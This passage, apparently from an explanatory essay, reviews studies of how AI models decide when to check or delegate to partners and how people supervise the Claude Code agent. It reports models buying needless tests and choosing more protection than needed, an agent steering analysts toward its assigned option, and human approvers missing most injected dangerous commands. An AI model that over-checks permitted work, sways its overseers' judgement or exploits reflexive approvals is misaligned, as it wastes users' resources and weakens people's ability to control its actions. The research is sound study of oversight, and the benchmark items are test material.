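Checking uses a turn as well as a coin. If every agent checks in the same round, nobody volunteers and one of them dies. In the series with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 5.6 times per game and its agents survived 44 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.1 checked 1.9 times per game and its agents survived 84 per cent. Of the deaths among Flash's agents, 99 per cent happened because nobody volunteered and 1 per cent because a volunteer gave a wrong password.

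GPT-5.1 had the highest score under every pattern of failures and Flash had the lowest. The ranking of the models between them depended on how often the partner failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as high as GPT-5.1 when the partner was always right, but when the partner made mistakes in the first two games, it scored 1.92 coins to Sonnet's 2.71.

Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible would not make them safe. That is right for this game, where delay leads to death. Heavy checking would look much better in a laboratory where a wrong result can't be corrected and a day's delay does no harm. The agents also share goals only loosely. Each keeps its own coins, and only the volunteer risks dying from a wrong password, so some of the hesitation may come from waiting for another agent to take the risk.

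Chen ran each model through only five series with a reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures, so the differences between models are uncertain. The puzzles were simple, and the scripted partner never responded to how the others treated it. A real collaborator might explain a mistake or work more carefully afterwards.

### Tests that aren't worth buying

Chen's experiment shows that models respond to a record, but it doesn't show whether they respond by the right amount. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the best decision exactly. Each scenario states how likely the partner is to succeed, how its skill may change and what each action costs. A model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, test the partner, help it or take over. They worked backwards through every possible sequence of events to find the choices with the lowest expected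 total cost.

The study evaluated seven models. In 74 of the scenarios, a model could first pay to test one of two partners, and was told that one of them might later be replaced. In 32 of these, the best choice was not to test. The table shows each model's overall accuracy and the number of needless tests it ran in those 32 scenarios.

| Model | Correct decisions | All three decisions correct | Needless tests, out of 32 | Tests with no value even before the fee |
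|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 12 |

Together, the models bought 108 needless tests. Of these, 61 had no value of information, because the best later decisions were the same whatever the result.

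The other 47 tests could improve a later decision, but by less than the fee. In one scenario, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The result would sometimes lead to a better choice later, which lowers expected losses by 0.046. Buying the test therefore raises the expected total cost by 0.254, from about 10.01 to 10.26. Sol was the only model that didn't buy it. Gemini bought the test, saw the source succeed and then made the best choice at every later step, so the wasteful purchase can't be detected from its later decisions alone.

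In all but one of the 108 cases, the model tested the partner who was certain to stay. Information about that partner would remain relevant, but it still wasn't worth the fee. Haiku also skipped testing in 8 of the 42 scenarios where testing was best, and Qwen did so in 5.

All 108 needless tests came before the partner had done any work, so they are evidence about how models treat a new partner, not about whether models keep checking one with a good record. In these 74 scenarios, the models decided wrongly 28 per cent of the time at the first step, 10 per cent at the second and 4 per cent at the third.

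### Learning from ordinary work

The same models often missed information they could have got without a test. In one scenario, an agent can follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected cost at first, 1.837 against 1.860. But the agent learns whether an adviser was right if it follows that adviser's route, whereas if it reserves both, it learns only whether at least one of them was right. This extra information makes following one adviser better over all three rounds, with an expected total cost of 8.68 against 9.28.

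In 15 scenarios of this kind, Sol always made the choice with the better long-term result, while Sonnet did so once and Haiku never. Chu and Huang also offered a version of seven of these tasks with an explicit audit worth buying, and Sonnet bought it every time, so its problem wasn't a general reluctance to buy information.

Ana could make the same mistake if she and Ben always analysed each batch together. They might get slightly better results at first, but she would learn little about how well he works alone.

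Models also tended to react to evidence in the right direction but too strongly. In one pair of histories, a partner working under a basic contract either passes or fails a quality check. The best response is to keep the basic contract after a pass and switch to one that rewards performance after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and a more protective guaranteed contract after a failure, which was more protection than they needed in both cases.

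Knowing the partner's reliability wasn't enough to prevent such mistakes. On 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities instead of having them work these out. Given the same history as before, Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right. Haiku corrected six and got five wrong that had been right. Ana might likewise estimate Ben's error rate perfectly and still check the wrong jobs.

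Most mistakes in the benchmark were minor. Even Haiku's decisions fell short of the best available action by only about 8 per cent of the gap between the best and the worst, on average. Each model went through each scenario only once, so another run might give somewhat different results. The models also received a complete list of rules and probabilities, which Ana will never have. Real work could be harder for them because they would have to estimate the probabilities, or easier because a familiar task might require less explicit calculation.

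### How people supervise AI agents

People who use an AI agent also gain experience of its work. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent take every action without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent.

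But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text. Anthropic's explanation is that as users gain experience, they switch from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something seems wrong.

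Under the simple formula, approvals should fall, as they did, if the agent has done well. But the study doesn't show that people reduced their checks because of the agent's record, or that they reduced them by the right amount. Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have switched it off once they found the setting. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it, so those who reached hundreds of sessions may have been the more trusting users.

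People can approve an action without checking it. When Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code on several plans in August 2026, it reported that users had been approving 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests were probably safe, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* suggests that many users were clicking by reflex.

An experiment by the company supports this. It paid 1,053 people to do programming work and, during each session, replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent stopped it, according to ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*. The share who stopped it fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

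A good record doesn't justify approving requests without reading them. After 50 safe requests, the simple formula still gives the next one about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. Reading it is worthwhile if stopping a dangerous command would save more than about 50 times the effort of reading, and deleting a company's data would do far more harm than that. However, the participants may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, and Anthropic used the results to justify its new default.

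Time pressure also affects how closely people check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, found that oversight varied with risk, task complexity, trust and time. One participant often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Another had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Such stories are evidence, but a reader who hears only about failures can't tell how common they are.

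*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that most developers found supervision demanding, even when their workload fell. It proposes, as a hypothesis for later research, that this demand leads them to approve code they don't fully understand. If so, a long series of approvals would be poor evidence that the agent's work was good.

Experts can also follow an agent on decisions they are supposed to make themselves. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. Because the assignment was random, the agent's better judgement can't explain this result. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agent had much of the real authority even though the analysts had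 formal authority.

One remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that an agent should confirm the goal and scope before it starts, then proceed automatically with low-risk actions and ask about risky ones. It should also make its changes easy to undo, so that people don't have to catch every problem beforehand. Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger questions. ITmedia reports that Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its individual requests, although a plan may also contain more to disagree with.
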